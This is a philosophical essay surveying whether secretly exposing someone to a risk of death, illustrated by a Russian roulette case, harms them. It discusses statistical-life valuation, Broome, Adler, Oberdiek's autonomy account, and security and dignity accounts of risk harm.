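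The bond is also a poor model of pure risk because buyers know about the danger. Suppose the directors hide their reckless investment, and it pays off before anyone finds out. The price never moves, so you could have sold the bond for $100 at any time during the year. You lost neither money nor any chance to sell, although one might insist that the bond was really worth less because a fully informed buyer would have offered less. This case is the closest financial equivalent of Roulette, and it is very hard to identify a loss in it.

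### The value of a statistical life

Since life insurance does not reveal what people would pay for their own safety, economists look at what they pay to reduce the danger. Suppose that each of 100,000 people faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death on average. The same figure comes from dividing one person's payment by the size of her risk:

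$100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10,000,000

The value of a statistical life is the total that 100,000 people would pay if each paid to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of their own death. Economists call the life statistical because nobody knows which of them would have died. *Valuing Life*, a textbook chapter, uses a risk of 1 in 10,000, so readers can find the value of their own lives by multiplying the amount they would pay to remove it by 10,000. Only someone who placed an infinite or enormous value on her life would give up everything beyond bare subsistence to remove so small a risk.

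The method works only for small risks. *Life and Death Choices*, another textbook chapter, shows why with two extreme cases. A person who pays $1,000 to save her life reveals only that her life is worth at least $1,000 to her. A person who agrees to die in exchange for a $10 billion payment to her estate reveals that she will accept that much or less. Such questions produce very different numbers, so economists ask about small changes in the probability of death instead.

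The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At that rate, removing a 1 in 100,000 risk of death is worth $142 to each person. The department raises the value each year in line with prices and real incomes.

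The transport department seems to credit a safer road with a small benefit to each of the thousands of people who use it, most of whom would never have crashed. That suggests it treats risk as a present cost, but it is unclear what the $100 in the example pays for. If people pay it only because they don't want to die, the $10 million is the price of preventing one death and includes nothing for exposure itself. If they pay it to be free of exposure as such, the $10 million leaves out the death, and the agency would have to add something for the person who would have died. The department uses the figure to value reductions in fatalities, which fits the first reading. People could have both motives, but the payment alone could not show how much each contributed.

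There are other reasons not to read the figure as a measure of harm. At $14.2 million per death, the one-in-six risk in Roulette would be worth about $2.4 million, which is more than most people could pay. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, since rich people can afford to pay more than poor people for the same reduction in risk. A notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission in the Federal Register (2026) cites reviews that put the median American estimate at about $7 million and found that income was among the main reasons estimates differ. If willingness to pay measured the harm, Shooter would do more harm by playing roulette with a rich housemate than with a poor one.

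Children raise a different problem, because they don't pay for their own safety. In 2024 the commission issued guidance that analysts, when testing how sensitive their results were to their assumptions, should use a value of $26 million for people under 18, twice the adult value. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and went back to a single figure for all ages, partly because the evidence was thin. A report behind the guidance relied on four studies that asked people what they would pay, including parents in Milan and Orlando, Florida. Parents' answers may be a good guide to how much a government should spend on protecting children, but they measure what a child's safety is worth to the parent, so they can't show that a risk already makes the child worse off.

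### Broome's objection

The philosopher and economist John Broome objected to this whole way of valuing lives when it was still fairly new. *Trying to Value a Life* (Broome 1978) starts from a common justification of cost-benefit analysis, that a project is good if those who gain from it can and do compensate those who lose, with some gain left over. The cost of a loss is then the smallest sum that would fully compensate the loser. But no finite sum would compensate someone whom a project kills at once and who can't leave the money to anyone, because money is no use to her when she is dead. It seems to follow that any project that kills anyone has an infinite cost, however much suffering it prevents.

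Broome credits the economist E. J. Mishan with the usual response to this problem. When a government launches a project, it generally doesn't know who will die. The project only slightly raises many people's risk of dying, and they would accept modest sums for that. The sums add up to a finite cost.

Broome thinks that Mishan's method, which values deaths by the compensation people would accept for the risk, makes the cost of a death depend on whether people know who will die. Suppose that a computer has already put the names of a project's victims in a sealed box. If officials open the box, the cost of the project becomes infinite, because the people named would refuse any sum. If they leave it closed, everyone accepts a small sum and the project goes ahead. Or suppose that a government proposes to close the only treatment centre for a rare, fatal disease while its own laboratory is still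 testing people for it. The government need pay only small sums if it decides before the results come in. Mishan's method can also make a project that will kill a thousand unknown people look better than one that will kill a single known person. If people ignore risks as small as one in ten million, a country of fifty million could kill five of its citizens at random and record no cost.

These cases lead Broome to say that "to know a probability is only a certain sort of ignorance." The people who are going to die have an interest in refusing every offer, and they accept only because they don't know they are the ones who will die. He concludes that the correct valuation is ex post, made when the project's effects are settled. On his view, an ex ante valuation measures the expectations the project creates rather than the project itself.

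Broome is concerned with the people who die, but his reasoning also applies to those who survive. Suppose that 100,000 people each accept $100 for a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and that one of them dies. If they had known the outcome, the one who died would have refused any sum, and the other 99,999 would have taken the risk for nothing. On an ex post valuation, the person who died suffered a loss that money can't measure, and the others lost nothing. Rowe's argument that a risk cannot by itself interfere with anyone's interests also implies that the survivors lost nothing. So nobody lost $100, although everyone agreed to that price.

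Broome thinks money is a poor measure of death, just as roses are a poor measure of large losses. No number of roses would compensate a person for a major loss, but that doesn't make the loss infinitely bad. So he doesn't conclude that a life is infinitely valuable or that governments must reject every project that kills someone. The compensation test can show that a project is good if nobody loses by it, but it can't settle whether a project is worth carrying out when somebody does.

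Broome's objection is strongest when the government could find out who will die and prefers not to, and weaker when nobody could know. People accept small risks every day for convenience or money, and they would be annoyed if the government stopped them because somebody was bound to be unlucky. If everyone has the same information and agrees to the same terms, it is harder to say that the government has tricked anyone. Broome anticipates this and replies that the government still knows that somebody will die and that no sum would be enough for that person. But even if the agreement justifies the project, it shows only that the survivors were willing to take the risk for $100, not that they were harmed.

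Broome, however, criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* for using willingness to pay to value the lives that will be lost to climate change, without adjusting for how rich or poor people are. The agency relied on the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which approves a project if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Broome's *How to value a person's life* (2022) contrasts willingness to pay with the method of health economists, who measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or years of life weighted by health. Judged ex post by that measure, Shooter took nothing from Target, who still has all the healthy years she would otherwise have had.

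### What Adler thinks

Later writers count Adler both among the philosophers who think risk is a harm and among the critics of Finkelstein's argument from preferences. Both descriptions are fair, because his answer depends on the kind of probability. In a 2003 article, he argued that death sets back the welfare of the person who dies. He thought risk also sets back a person's welfare when it means a subjective probability, which is someone's degree of belief that the person will die. But he denied that risk does so when it means a frequency, which is how often similar people die from the same threat.

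Adler concluded from this that American agencies should stop their usual practice of deciding how strictly to regulate a toxin by looking at the frequency of deaths among the people most exposed to it, or among typical people. He also thought that imposing a risk in the frequency sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if liability requires harm.

In the 2025 book, Adler keeps the distinction between the two kinds of probability and is more specific about when a belief makes someone's life go worse. To test whether frequencies matter, he imagines two versions of a woman's life. Abby's dates of birth and death and everything else that happens to her are the same in both, except that in one she belongs to groups whose members die early more often. He sees no reason why that alone should make her prefer the version without those memberships, and thinks people with such a preference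 are so unusual that policymakers can ignore them. Herington would disagree, since he says many of us would choose Carol's life over Bao's. If Herington is right, the preference is not so unusual, although it may still be only a habit of avoiding early death.

Adler also considers theories on which things such as achievement or friendship are good for people whether or not they want them. He agrees with Perry that such theories do not support the idea that a frequency can be a loss. If we describe the case in full causal detail and the world is deterministic, the frequency of death among cases exactly like it is either 0 or 100 per cent. If it is 100 per cent, the loss is just the death. If we describe the case less fully, we can get almost any figure by choosing a different reference class. Adler allows that in a world with real chance the figure might lie in between, but he finds it hard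 to see why being in such a class would be bad for a person.

Adler thinks beliefs about a risk can make a life go worse in two ways. A person who fears death because she believes she may die is worse off than someone who has the same unpleasant feelings without the belief. And someone who imposes a risk that he believes may kill another person, and acts from an attitude such as contempt, may be injuring her dignity. Adler's example is a man who despises his victim and plays Russian roulette with her without her knowledge. Neither loss is a fall in expected welfare or a price the victim would have paid to avoid the risk. Target felt no fear, so on Adler's view whether Shooter made her life worse depends on Shooter's beliefs and attitude.

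## Risk as a loss of safe options

Oberdiek rejected Finkelstein's appeal to preferences. On his view, putting people in danger takes away safe options they could have chosen. Losing those options can be bad even for someone who never notices the loss or wouldn't have used them.

### Traps and the author of a life

Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, begins by asking why imposing a risk on someone needs a justification at all, a question he thinks others have overlooked. Negligence law is meant to separate justified risks from unjustified ones, which makes sense only if imposing a risk needs a justification.

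Oberdiek also discusses a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian. He thinks the pedestrian could truthfully say the driver wronged her, even if she felt no fear. Her complaint can't be about material harm, which for Oberdiek includes emotional distress as well as injury. He therefore argues that the driver set back a nonmaterial interest, her interest in autonomy.

He takes his idea of autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz. For Raz, an autonomous person is the author of her own life. She needs the mental ability to form and carry out plans, freedom from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of acceptable options. Someone stuck in a pit, who can choose only when to eat and sleep, lacks that range. The options must also differ in ways that matter, so a choice of many similar soups would not help him much.

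Raz thinks an autonomous life is valuable in itself, and having enough options is part of living one. An option can therefore matter to someone who never takes it. A nurse who could have become an engineer has had more say in her life than a nurse who had no other job open to her, even if their careers go the same way.

Oberdiek also compares risks to traps. Suppose someone hides a trap on a path you sometimes use, but you go another way that week and the trapper removes it before you come back. You were not injured and did not know about the trap, but you could not have used the path safely that week. A trap, he writes in his 2017 book *Imposing Risk*, "renders unacceptable the exercise of the option" of stepping where it lies. If someone laid enough traps, you would have nowhere safe to go and hardly any autonomy left. Oberdiek concludes that imposing a risk can also diminish a person's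 autonomy, and that this harms her.

In a 2009 article, Oberdiek applies the idea to a shooting. Someone fires at you without your knowledge, and the bullet passes just beside your head. He thinks the shot severely restricted your freedom to move safely, because one step to the left would have killed you.

Kenneth Simons, a tort scholar who reviewed the book for the online journal Jotwell, finds some support for this in an example of John Locke's. A man wakes up in a room and doesn't know the door has been locked. He enjoys talking to the person he finds there and doesn't try to leave. Locke says that he stays voluntarily but is not free to go. The man seems to lack something, even though he doesn't notice or mind.

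This account has an advantage over Finkelstein's because it implies that Bill has also harmed the passenger who loves flying in defective aircraft. She has lost the option of a safe flight, just like everyone else on board. The account does not imply that every risk is a harm. Oberdiek says that a trap in a remote forest does not affect his autonomy in his working life in the city. At the other extreme, a person surely loses autonomy well before a danger leaves her only the option she is taking. Most risks fall between these extremes.

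Oberdiek judges whether an option is safe by the evidence a reasonable person would have. If he used all the facts, a path with a trap that was going to jam would have counted as safe all along. He adds that when a risk fits several descriptions, people should use the gravest, so a mining company has to consider the risk to miners, not the lower risk to everyone who lives in coal country. Simons wonders where this stops, since inattentive miners and miners who are already ill face an even higher risk. Rowe makes the more basic objection that a probability in someone's mind can't remove an option.

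A lost option is a harm only if it makes the person worse off. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, assumes that autonomy is one component of well-being, as Oberdiek's argument requires. But Wall notes that many people also value autonomy apart from its effect on our interests. They think that a doctor must accept a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment even when the treatment would be better for her. If autonomy mattered only in this way, Shooter could fail to respect Target's autonomy without making her worse off. And if only pleasure and pain affect well-being, an option that you neither use nor miss adds nothing to it.

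Maheshwari finds a tension between Oberdiek's two main sources. Feinberg's welfare interests are only means to other goals, but Raz values an autonomous life for its own sake, so autonomy doesn't fit well among Feinberg's welfare interests. This doesn't seem very damaging, because Oberdiek could drop Feinberg's terminology and still say that losing autonomy is bad for people. Maheshwari then considers that version.

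### Ferretti and overall freedom

Ferretti (2016), in *Risk imposition and freedom*, also thinks that risk leaves people with fewer opportunities, but she describes this as a loss of overall freedom. She takes this concept of freedom from the political philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter, and understands it empirically as the range of unimpeded actions available to a person, whether or not those actions are worth doing. She therefore doesn't need to rely on Raz's view of a good life or say how many options are enough.

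It is harder to explain how a risk impedes an action that the person could in fact have performed. If there is a faulty trap on your path, you may well reach the other end. A defender of this view could weight each action by the chance that nothing will stop you. If the trap works one time in twenty, you would keep 95 per cent of your freedom to walk the path. On this measure, Shooter would have greatly reduced Target's freedom, because there was a one-in-six chance that Target would never do anything again.

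This is close to measuring the fall in expected welfare, but with possible actions in place of possible levels of well-being, and it has the same weakness. Target's one-in-six chance of losing all her freedom doesn't mean that she had already lost a sixth of it.

### Options that nobody tries to use

Oberdiek and Ferretti both assume that you lose something when an option you weren't going to take disappears. Bowen examines this assumption with a case he calls Two Doors. Chooser can go through door A or door B, which stand for two different and valuable things she could do. Locker secretly locks door B. Chooser goes through door A and never finds out. If autonomy requires an adequate range of options, Locker has frustrated Chooser's autonomy, even though she did what she wanted.

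Some theories of autonomy have no such requirement. Bowen constructs one from the work of the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti, who holds that a choice isn't voluntary if someone makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. Someone had locked door B, but that isn't why Chooser picked door A. On this theory, her choice was therefore autonomous, as long as it also fits her considered view of which desires to act on.

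A kind of case that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made famous supports the same conclusion. Suppose a scientist was ready to press a button that would make you vote for a certain candidate, but you voted for her anyway, so he never pressed it. You couldn't have done otherwise, yet the vote seems to be your own.

People don't know about pure risks, so they never choose something because a pure risk has closed off the alternatives. If a theory like Olsaretti's is right, a pure risk does not diminish anyone's autonomy in this way. Bowen claims only that Oberdiek's account depends on a disputed view about autonomy, not that such a theory is right.

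Oberdiek could reply that Olsaretti's theory is about when a particular choice is a person's own, while Raz's is about what a person needs to shape her life. Chooser's choice can be her own even though she had less to choose from. This reply seems correct, but it makes it harder to treat a brief risk as a harm, because one locked door hardly affects how far Chooser is the author of her life.

Maheshwari makes a similar point about paths. If Bill puts a trap on one of them and you still have a variety of safe walks, he may have acted wrongly, but not by leaving you without an adequate range of options. Oberdiek could reply that losing any option diminishes a person's autonomy a little. But people remove one another's options all the time without endangering anyone. If you weren't going to a concert, you would hardly say that the person who bought the last ticket harmed you.

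This reply also leaves out the danger. Suppose Bill had put up a high fence instead of laying a trap. If you walked elsewhere that week and never learned of the fence or the trap, you would have lost the same path in both cases. Yet laying the trap seems far worse, and the obvious reason is that you might have stepped in it.

### What Target could have done

Roulette is especially difficult for Oberdiek because Target was asleep and wasn't choosing anything. Bowen asks what valuable option Shooter took from her. He uses a longer version of Two Doors to argue that it isn't enough to reply that Shooter put all her future choices in danger. In this version, door A leads to a choice between A1 and A2, and door B leads to a choice between B1 and B2. Locker again locks door B, and Chooser again goes through door A.

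Even if Locker spoiled her choice between A and B, he didn't spoil her choice between A1 and A2. He only created a risk that she would never get to choose between A1 and A2. Otherwise, a single choice that wasn't autonomous could spoil every choice she made for the rest of her life. Similarly, Target can choose a job or a place to live as freely as if Shooter had done nothing.

Oberdiek can give a better answer by appealing to his broad view of options. He borrows the economist Amartya Sen's phrase "doings and beings" and holds that how people choose to be is as central to autonomy as what they choose to do. Target chose to spend the night asleep in her own bed, and for a few seconds Shooter made that unsafe. Bowen allows that Shooter might have stopped Target's choice to go to sleep from being autonomous.

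Anthony Sebok, reviewing the 2012 article in Jotwell, objects that the loss of safe options ends when the danger does. He imagines someone secretly playing Russian roulette with you while you sit at dinner. Once the risk has passed, "your options return to where they were", and he finds it difficult to see how the risk reduced your autonomy.

This doesn't show that you lost nothing, since a man locked in a room for an hour wasn't free to leave during that hour, even if he is free afterward. But it suggests that the loss in Roulette was small. Target was without a safe place to sleep for a few seconds, which doesn't seem nearly bad enough to explain why Shooter's act was so serious.

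Counting options can also rank dangers wrongly. Simons imagines that you are sitting in a chair and plan to stay there. In one version, someone fires a gun at you that will kill you only if you sit perfectly still. In another, someone sets up a contraption that will kill you if you move at all. The gun makes only sitting still unsafe, while the contraption makes every other option unsafe. By that count, the contraption should damage your autonomy more, but firing the gun seems much worse because it is far more likely to kill you. Oberdiek could give extra weight to the option you are actually taking, but the reason would be that you are likely to get hurt if that option is unsafe, not that you have fewer options.

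Other risks do not depend on what a person chooses. In another of Simons's cases, a surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient, and it could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. Saying that all his options have become unsafe only restates that he is at risk whatever he does, so here it does not explain why being at risk is bad for him. Target was in a similar position, since she could do nothing about the gun while she slept.

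Even when a risk does remove options, people may not mind it for that reason. Simons also describes a patient whose surgeon negligently makes him more likely to have a fatal heart attack. The patient can't exercise hard, smoke or overeat as safely as before, but Simons doubts that this is why he would be upset if he found out on his deathbed. Placani has a similar doubt about the bullet that passes someone's head. She thinks the victim would care that someone had tried to kill her and could have succeeded, not that she couldn't safely step to the left.

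Oberdiek could accept this and say that lost options are one of the bad things about risks. A comment below Sebok's review in Jotwell gives the example of the gun and the contraption, but says that Oberdiek may have identified one reason among many against imposing risks. That seems right for the hidden trap on a path, though in Roulette the case against imposing the risk would have to rest almost entirely on the other reasons.

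### How likely the trap is to work

Larger risks are worse than smaller ones, other things being equal, and Oberdiek's account does not obviously reflect this. He holds that a risk affects autonomy through the possibility of harm, not its probability. Maheshwari imagines three traps outside your front door, which work 1 time in 2, 1 time in 20 and 1 time in 200. Each could catch you if you stepped there, so on his account each seems to diminish your autonomy by the same amount. If this loss of autonomy is what makes it wrong to lay the traps, it is equally wrong to lay any of the three, which is hard to believe. Ordinary acts would also count as harms, which was one of her objections to Finkelstein's view.

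Oberdiek's word "unacceptable" suggests the reply that whether you can acceptably step somewhere depends on how likely the trap is to work and how badly it would hurt you. A 1 in 200 chance of a pinched toe doesn't close off your front step, but a 1 in 200 chance of death probably does. On this view, most everyday risks wouldn't close off options, because they are too small to make anything unacceptable. But the reply doesn't distinguish the three traps if all of them are deadly. No sensible person would step on any of them, so each closes off the step completely.

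One could say instead that an option gets gradually worse as it becomes more dangerous. This would put the traps in the right order, but it would measure how good your prospects are if you take the option. We would again need a reason to think that worse prospects are already a loss.

Maheshwari also objects that Oberdiek's account makes the loss of autonomy the same whether or not the trap catches you, since you lose safe options either way. This objection is less convincing, because a person caught in the trap can't go anywhere, while a person who avoids it has lost only one way out of the house.

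Simons thinks the comparison with traps is misleading, because a trapper means to restrict someone's freedom. In his example, X lays a trap to confine a man, with a 10 per cent chance of catching him. Y carelessly digs a ditch around a man he hasn't noticed, with an 80 per cent chance that the man will fall in and be stuck for just as long. On Oberdiek's account, Y restricts the man's autonomy much more, although only X intended to restrict anyone.

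Oberdiek can accept this result because he distinguishes whether an act is permissible from how much blame the person deserves for it. He could say that Y did more to restrict the man's options and that X deserves more blame. Still, if we dislike hidden traps partly because we dislike the people who set them, the comparison is weaker evidence that a speeding driver harms the people he passes.

### People who cannot choose

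Only someone who can choose how to live can lose autonomy in Raz's sense. Babies can't yet make such choices, and neither can some people with severe cognitive disabilities or advanced Alzheimer's disease. Suppose Shooter plays roulette with a sleeping baby. The baby has no such choices for her to narrow, so on Oberdiek's account the risk does not harm the baby. But her act is clearly wrong, and it seems no less wrong than playing roulette with Target.

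Bowen raises two difficulties for this view. First, it is implausible that the same risk harms an adult but not a baby, since other things that harm adults, such as a kick, also harm babies and dogs. Second, even if we accept that difference, lost autonomy can't be what generally makes it wrong to impose risks, because it is missing from an equally bad case, Placani's example of a gunman who fires at a person in a coma. That person has no freedom to step to the left, so the bullet can't restrict it.

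One possible reply is that the baby will be able to choose later. Feinberg wrote about a child's right to an open future, and Oberdiek describes imposing a risk as narrowing a person's open future. Someone can narrow a baby's future without her noticing. If her guardian gambles away the money for her education, she will have fewer options at eighteen. But a baby who survives a pure risk has lost no such options. Bowen points out that a killer would deny her the opportunity to lead an autonomous life, but that if she lives she still has it. The reply also doesn't cover people who will never be able to choose.

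A defender could instead require less of the person at risk. Many people with cognitive disabilities choose what to eat and where to sit, and a toddler can choose which part of the garden to play in. A hidden trap makes some of the garden unsafe for her much as it does for her mother. Ferretti's account suits this reply better than Oberdiek's, since a toddler or a dog can perform unimpeded actions without being the author of a life. But the reply would not cover a newborn or a person in a coma. And Raz's reason for caring about options, that people need them to shape their lives, doesn't apply to a dog.

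The remaining possibility is that imposing risks on babies is wrong for a different reason, perhaps that the baby might have died. Whatever that reason is, it probably applies to Target as well, so lost autonomy would at most make Shooter's treatment of Target worse. This view is consistent, since an act can be wrong for several reasons. But it suggests that playing Russian roulette with an adult is worse than playing with a baby, and few people would agree.

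Babies are also a problem for preference accounts, as Maheshwari's example of a baby on Bill's aircraft showed. A baby wants milk and warmth, but she can't want to avoid risk without some idea of what risk is. Imagining what she would say if asked doesn't tell us what she actually wants. Finkelstein could appeal to what the baby would prefer if she understood her situation. Presumably she would prefer to be safe, but only because safety is good for her, so the preference doesn't explain why safety is good for her.

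Preference accounts may do better than Oberdiek's with people who have lost the ability to choose. A woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease may have wanted for decades to be safe in her old age. If a desire can still count after a person has forgotten it, someone who endangers her frustrates that desire, whether or not she has any autonomy left. Oberdiek's account does better with people who don't exist yet. Maheshwari notes that when we expose future generations to the risks of climate change, we know nothing about what they will prefer. But we can expect most of them to be able to choose how to live, and to need safe options to do so.

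## Risk as a loss of security or dignity

A baby can't choose how to live, but she can be safe or in danger, and most parents would say that being safe is good for her. Perhaps Shooter simply deprived Target of security. Security means having one's interests protected against what could happen as well as what does happen. Target survived, but while Shooter was playing, only luck protected her life.

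Security is useful because people whose interests are secure usually keep what they have. But Target was lucky and never knew she was at risk, so Shooter harmed her by making her less secure only if security is good for her in itself.

### What it is to be secure

Herington treats security as the security of a particular good, such as health or an income, and measures it by the probability that a person will enjoy it. He distinguishes three senses. A person's fact-relative security is the objective probability that she will enjoy the good, given how the world is now. Her belief-relative security is how strongly she believes that she will. The affect of security is a feeling of calm assurance, which Epicurus counted as part of happiness.

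A person can have one of these without the others. Someone with an anxiety disorder may believe she is safe and still not feel calm. An undocumented migrant who takes anti-anxiety medication may feel calm while knowing he could lose his home and job. Target's beliefs and feelings were the same as on any other night, so if Shooter took any security from her, it was fact-relative security.

She may not have lost even her fact-relative security, because the empty chamber was already in line when Shooter pulled the trigger. If that security ever fell, it fell while the cylinder was still turning and recovered before then.

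Daemen's doctoral thesis on the value of security, *Just to be sure?* (2024), replaces Herington's probabilities with facts. On her account, a tenant has security of her home if she will in fact keep it, believes that she will, and does not fear losing it. Taken literally, this implies that Target had complete security of her life all night, because she was going to live, believed it and was not afraid. Anyone who thinks that Shooter made Target insecure must therefore have in mind what might have happened to her.

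### Plans that depend on staying alive

John (2011), in *Security, Knowledge and Well-being*, asks whether people who may be unable to meet their physical needs in future are already worse off now. He thinks that they are, and his reason has to do with planning. He calls something a vital need if a person can't function normally without it. Herington reconstructs his argument like this:

1. A person who can't make reasonable plans is worse off for it.
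2. She can't make reasonable plans unless she can reasonably take it for granted that she will meet her vital needs.
3. She can't reasonably take this for granted if there is in fact a grave risk that she won't meet them.
4. So a grave risk to her vital needs makes her worse off.

The argument doesn't depend on what people want, and it explains why a risk to someone's life matters more than a risk to her umbrella. It also places the loss in the present, since people plan now for what they will do later.

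Herington rejects the third step. He thinks a person needs to believe she is safe in order to plan, but the belief doesn't have to be true. Suppose that Ava, Bao and Carol, from his own example, each consider starting a seven-year medical training at thirty. Carol is healthy and can count on living to finish it. Ava knows about her heart defect and has an 8 per cent chance of surviving that long, so for her the training is a gamble. Bao has the same 8 per cent chance, but the laboratory wrongly told her she was healthy, so she can plan just as Carol does.

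John could reply that Bao's plans only look reasonable. His definition of complete physical security, which Daemen quotes, requires in part that there is warrant for a belief about plausible futures and that the belief would be true. The laboratory's report gives Bao some warrant for thinking that she will live, but she is not safe. Still, she reasoned well from the evidence she had, which is what people usually mean by a reasonable plan.

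It is also hard to see how the false assumption made her worse off. Herington suggests that planning may be valuable because people who carry out a plan achieve their goals instead of reaching them by accident. Bao would have qualified as a doctor by studying and passing her exams, not by luck, even though she was lucky to live long enough to do so. Similarly, a marathon runner achieves no less if a bridge on the route nearly collapsed under her without anyone knowing.

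The same reply applies to Roulette. Target went to bed with plans for the next day, took it for granted that she would wake up, and had good evidence that she would. She then carried out her plans. John's argument also doesn't apply to babies, because they don't make plans.

### Insecure lives

In *Disadvantage* (2007), the political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit argue that people are disadvantaged when their functionings are insecure, not only when they lack them. "Functionings" is Sen's term for the things a person manages to do and be, such as having a home or being healthy. A family that could lose its home at a month's notice is worse off than a family with a long lease, even if neither ever has to move.

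That seems right, but the insecurity in such examples is seldom a pure risk. The family knows what the landlord could do, worries about it, and puts up with a leaking roof because they are afraid to complain. To test whether the insecurity is bad in itself, we would have to imagine a family whose lease contains a flaw that nobody notices in twenty years, and it is much harder to say what that family lacked.

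Herington accepts that fact-relative security matters ex ante, when we compare how disadvantaged people are. A housing ministry that discovered a flaw in a thousand leases ought to correct them all. But, as with expected welfare, the ministry's good reason to correct the leases doesn't show that every family had already lost something.

In his paper about Ava, Bao and Carol, Herington accepts only that subjective security is part of well-being, but he seems to have taken the opposite view elsewhere. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Security and Distribution, or Should You Care about Merely Possible Losses?*, criticises him for claiming that merely being at risk of losing basic goods lowers a person's well-being, whether the risk is objective or subjective.

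### Depending on luck

Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, instead defines security as the robust avoidance of wrongful harm, taking the notion of a robust good from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Friendship is one of Pettit's examples. Someone who would drop you as soon as you lost your money isn't your friend, even if you stay rich all your life. Similarly, Lazar thinks that to be secure, you must avoid wrongful harm both as things actually are and in relevant circumstances where you are less lucky.

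This account avoids the difficulty about the empty chamber. Herington separates robustness from probability with the example of a rich man whose friends care for him only because of his money. If he is almost certain to stay rich, he is almost certain to keep their care, but the care isn't robust, because they would not care for him if he were poor. Target was in a similar position when Shooter pulled the trigger. The gun no longer had any chance of firing, but it would have fired if the cylinder had stopped one place further round.

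So Target's safety was not robust, but it is a further question whether that was bad for her. Lazar gives two reasons to think it was. One is that people who depend on luck have less control over their lives, and so are less autonomous. The earlier difficulty about babies and others who can't lead autonomous lives applies here too. This reason also doesn't explain what was special about that night. Target was asleep and had no control over whether Shooter came into her room, but she had no more control on the nights when Shooter stayed in bed, when she was relying on Shooter's good will.

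His other reason is about good will. People are secure largely because others are disposed not to threaten them, to protect them, and to make up for it when protection fails. Lazar thinks that a person is better off for being the object of such concern, even if she never needs it. This is plausible for housemates but less so for strangers. Target would surely feel she had lost something if she found out how little her life meant to Shooter. But it is hard to believe that your life is going worse because a driver in another city, whom you will never meet, has no concern for other people's safety.

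Another problem is that Shooter presumably cared very little about Target's life before she picked up the gun. If this lack of concern is what makes Target worse off, Target was already worse off by then, and pulling the trigger may have added nothing. On the counterfactual account, only what the act changed can count as harm.

Lazar discusses a related gap between what people do and what they are disposed to do. He imagines a demolition worker, Allie, who blows up a building when she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that someone is inside, but who would also have gone ahead at 80 per cent. He tentatively concludes that a victim's complaint should rest only on the attitude Allie committed herself to by acting. That is a sensible way to judge her action, but it doesn't show that the action made anyone less secure than her character already had.

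Herington notes that Pettit's goods don't need to be robust against every change. Love requires that someone would still care for you if their feelings towards you shifted, but not if they had a stroke. Pettit values these goods because they protect people from the arbitrary will of others, and the view that imposing a risk can be a form of domination rests on the same idea. Bao's risk comes from a heart defect rather than another person's will, so Bao lacks no protection of this kind. Apart from what people believe and feel, the part of security that looks most like a good in itself depends on how other people treat us.

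### Being made a target

Placani considers only people whom someone intentionally puts at risk without their consent. She argues that someone who shoots at you in order to hurt you acts for a bad reason, so firing the shot is wrong even if it misses, unless something such as self-defence justifies it. She also argues that you have a legitimate interest in not being a target, because a person who makes you one denies that you are his moral equal. Following Feinberg, she takes harm to be a setback to such an interest, and concludes that the shooter harms you by firing at you, whether or not the bullet hits.

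Because this harm to dignity depends on a person's reasons for acting, two acts that look the same can differ in whether they cause it. A man who grabs a woman's arm to assault her has treated her as a target even before he does anything worse. If he grabs it to pull her out of the path of a car, he may bruise her arm just as badly, but he hasn't failed to respect her.

In another of Placani's cases, a daughter aims a gun at her mother from a distance, intending to kill her, but a passing car blocks the shot. Placani thinks the mother is worse off than she was before. She is also worse off than she would have been if her daughter had left the gun alone, so this is a harm on both Perry's comparison and the counterfactual one.

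This account requires dignity to be something a person can lose. If dignity belonged to all human beings simply because they are human, nobody could damage it. Placani therefore treats it as a relation between people, consisting of the regard they can rightly demand from one another. This helps her with cases that trouble Oberdiek. Someone who fires at a patient in a coma takes no options from the patient but still denies her worth, and the same seems true of firing at a baby.

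The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd has argued that it is circular to call the risk of a wrong a wrong, since we would need to know what the wrong is before we could say what the risk is a risk of. Placani replies that her own account involves two different harms. Firing at you disrespects you, and if the bullet hits, it also wounds you. The harm of being put at risk is the disrespect, not the wound, so her account isn't circular.

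Perry objects to the idea of risk harm because he thinks that only setbacks to basic interests are harms, and that your interest in not being at risk derives from your more basic interest in not being injured. But his own list of basic interests includes dignity, and, as Placani says, he assumes without argument that imposing a risk sets back none of these interests.

Dignity is less clearly a welfare interest in Feinberg's sense. Placani counts it as one because people can't carry out their plans unless others treat them fairly. But nobody other than Shooter treated Target differently the next morning, and her plans went ahead. So if Shooter set back her dignity, being disrespected must be bad for Target even when it doesn't interfere with anything she does. People who think the secret told at the party was bad for you may well accept this, but others will not.

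### Disrespect without danger

On the dignity account, only people can cause risk harm, because it requires disrespect, though anything can cause outcome harm. A branch that falls from a dead tree can break a child's arm, but the danger that it will fall doesn't harm her unless somebody has deliberately put her under it.

Placani can accept this, since she claims only that some risks are harmful. Insults also come only from people, and nobody finds that strange. But the comparison with insults suggests that the harm lies in how Shooter treated Target, not in the danger Target was in.

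Suppose a friend has secretly taken the round out of Shooter's revolver. Shooter goes into the bedroom and pulls the trigger, believing she has a one in six chance of killing Target. Target is in no danger from the gun, but Shooter has shown as much disregard for Target's life as if the round were still there. Placani assumes that an attacker must actually make harm more likely, but it is hard to see why the insult should depend on that.

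Lazar also argues that risky acts can be disrespectful, and that the disrespect depends on what the agent believes. Suppose Allie hears a scream from the building that any reasonable person would think was human. She sincerely takes it for the cry of a bushbaby, a small African primate that can sound human, although the building is in central London. She therefore puts the chance that someone is inside at 1 per cent, when she should have put it at 80 per cent. Lazar judges her disrespect by the 1 per cent. Her mistake makes her less disrespectful, but it does not make the man inside any safer.

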